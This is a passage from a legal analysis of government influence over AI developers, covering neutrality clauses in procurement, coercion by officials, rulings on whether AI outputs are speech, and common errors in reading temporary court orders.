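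The redrafted clause would no longer pressure a vendor to change its public model. The drafter would also have to decide how closely to check vendors. Hickok (2026) criticized the federal memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for requiring too little scrutiny of existing contracts. An agency could run its own tests, but would then face the disputes over who measures neutrality and how.

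The minister could make her case lawfully by publishing the housing figures and explaining why she thinks the chatbot is wrong. She should not mention the audit, and another official should conduct it. She would lose the privacy of the call and most of her leverage, and the developer could ignore her.

### Mistakes that would change the analysis

Temporary rulings are easy to mistake for decisions on the merits. Chung (2026), in *Minute Order*, paused enforcement of Colorado's AI law only because the parties had agreed to the pause. In Minnesota, no court had decided whether the nudification ban was constitutional, but someone who read the September and October orders as final would think the ban had been upheld and then struck down.

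Courts have not settled whether AI outputs are speech. Barthold argues that they are, but Judge Conway declined to decide in *Garcia*. Courts disagree even about social media feeds. In August 2026, Judge Davila refused to block California's restrictions on personalized feeds (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticized the judge for protecting decisions to block speech but not decisions to recommend it.

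A ruling that a company is responsible for an output also does not settle whether the company has a right to choose that output, since providers in China are responsible for outputs they have no right to choose. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, by the journalist Glyn Moody (2026), reports one such ruling, in which a Munich court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers and treated its AI Overview, the summary above its search results, as Google's own content.

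A third error is to read a rule about government purchases, such as the White House order, as a ban that applies to the open market. The opposite error is to excuse a wider penalty, such as Hegseth's order to defense contractors, because it began with a government purchase.

A private company's choice is not state action just because it resembles what officials want. If a developer decides for itself that its chatbot should refuse questions about elections, users have no First Amendment claim under *Halleck*. If the refusals begin the day after a minister's call, the timing is a good reason to look for evidence of coercion, but the company may already have planned the change.
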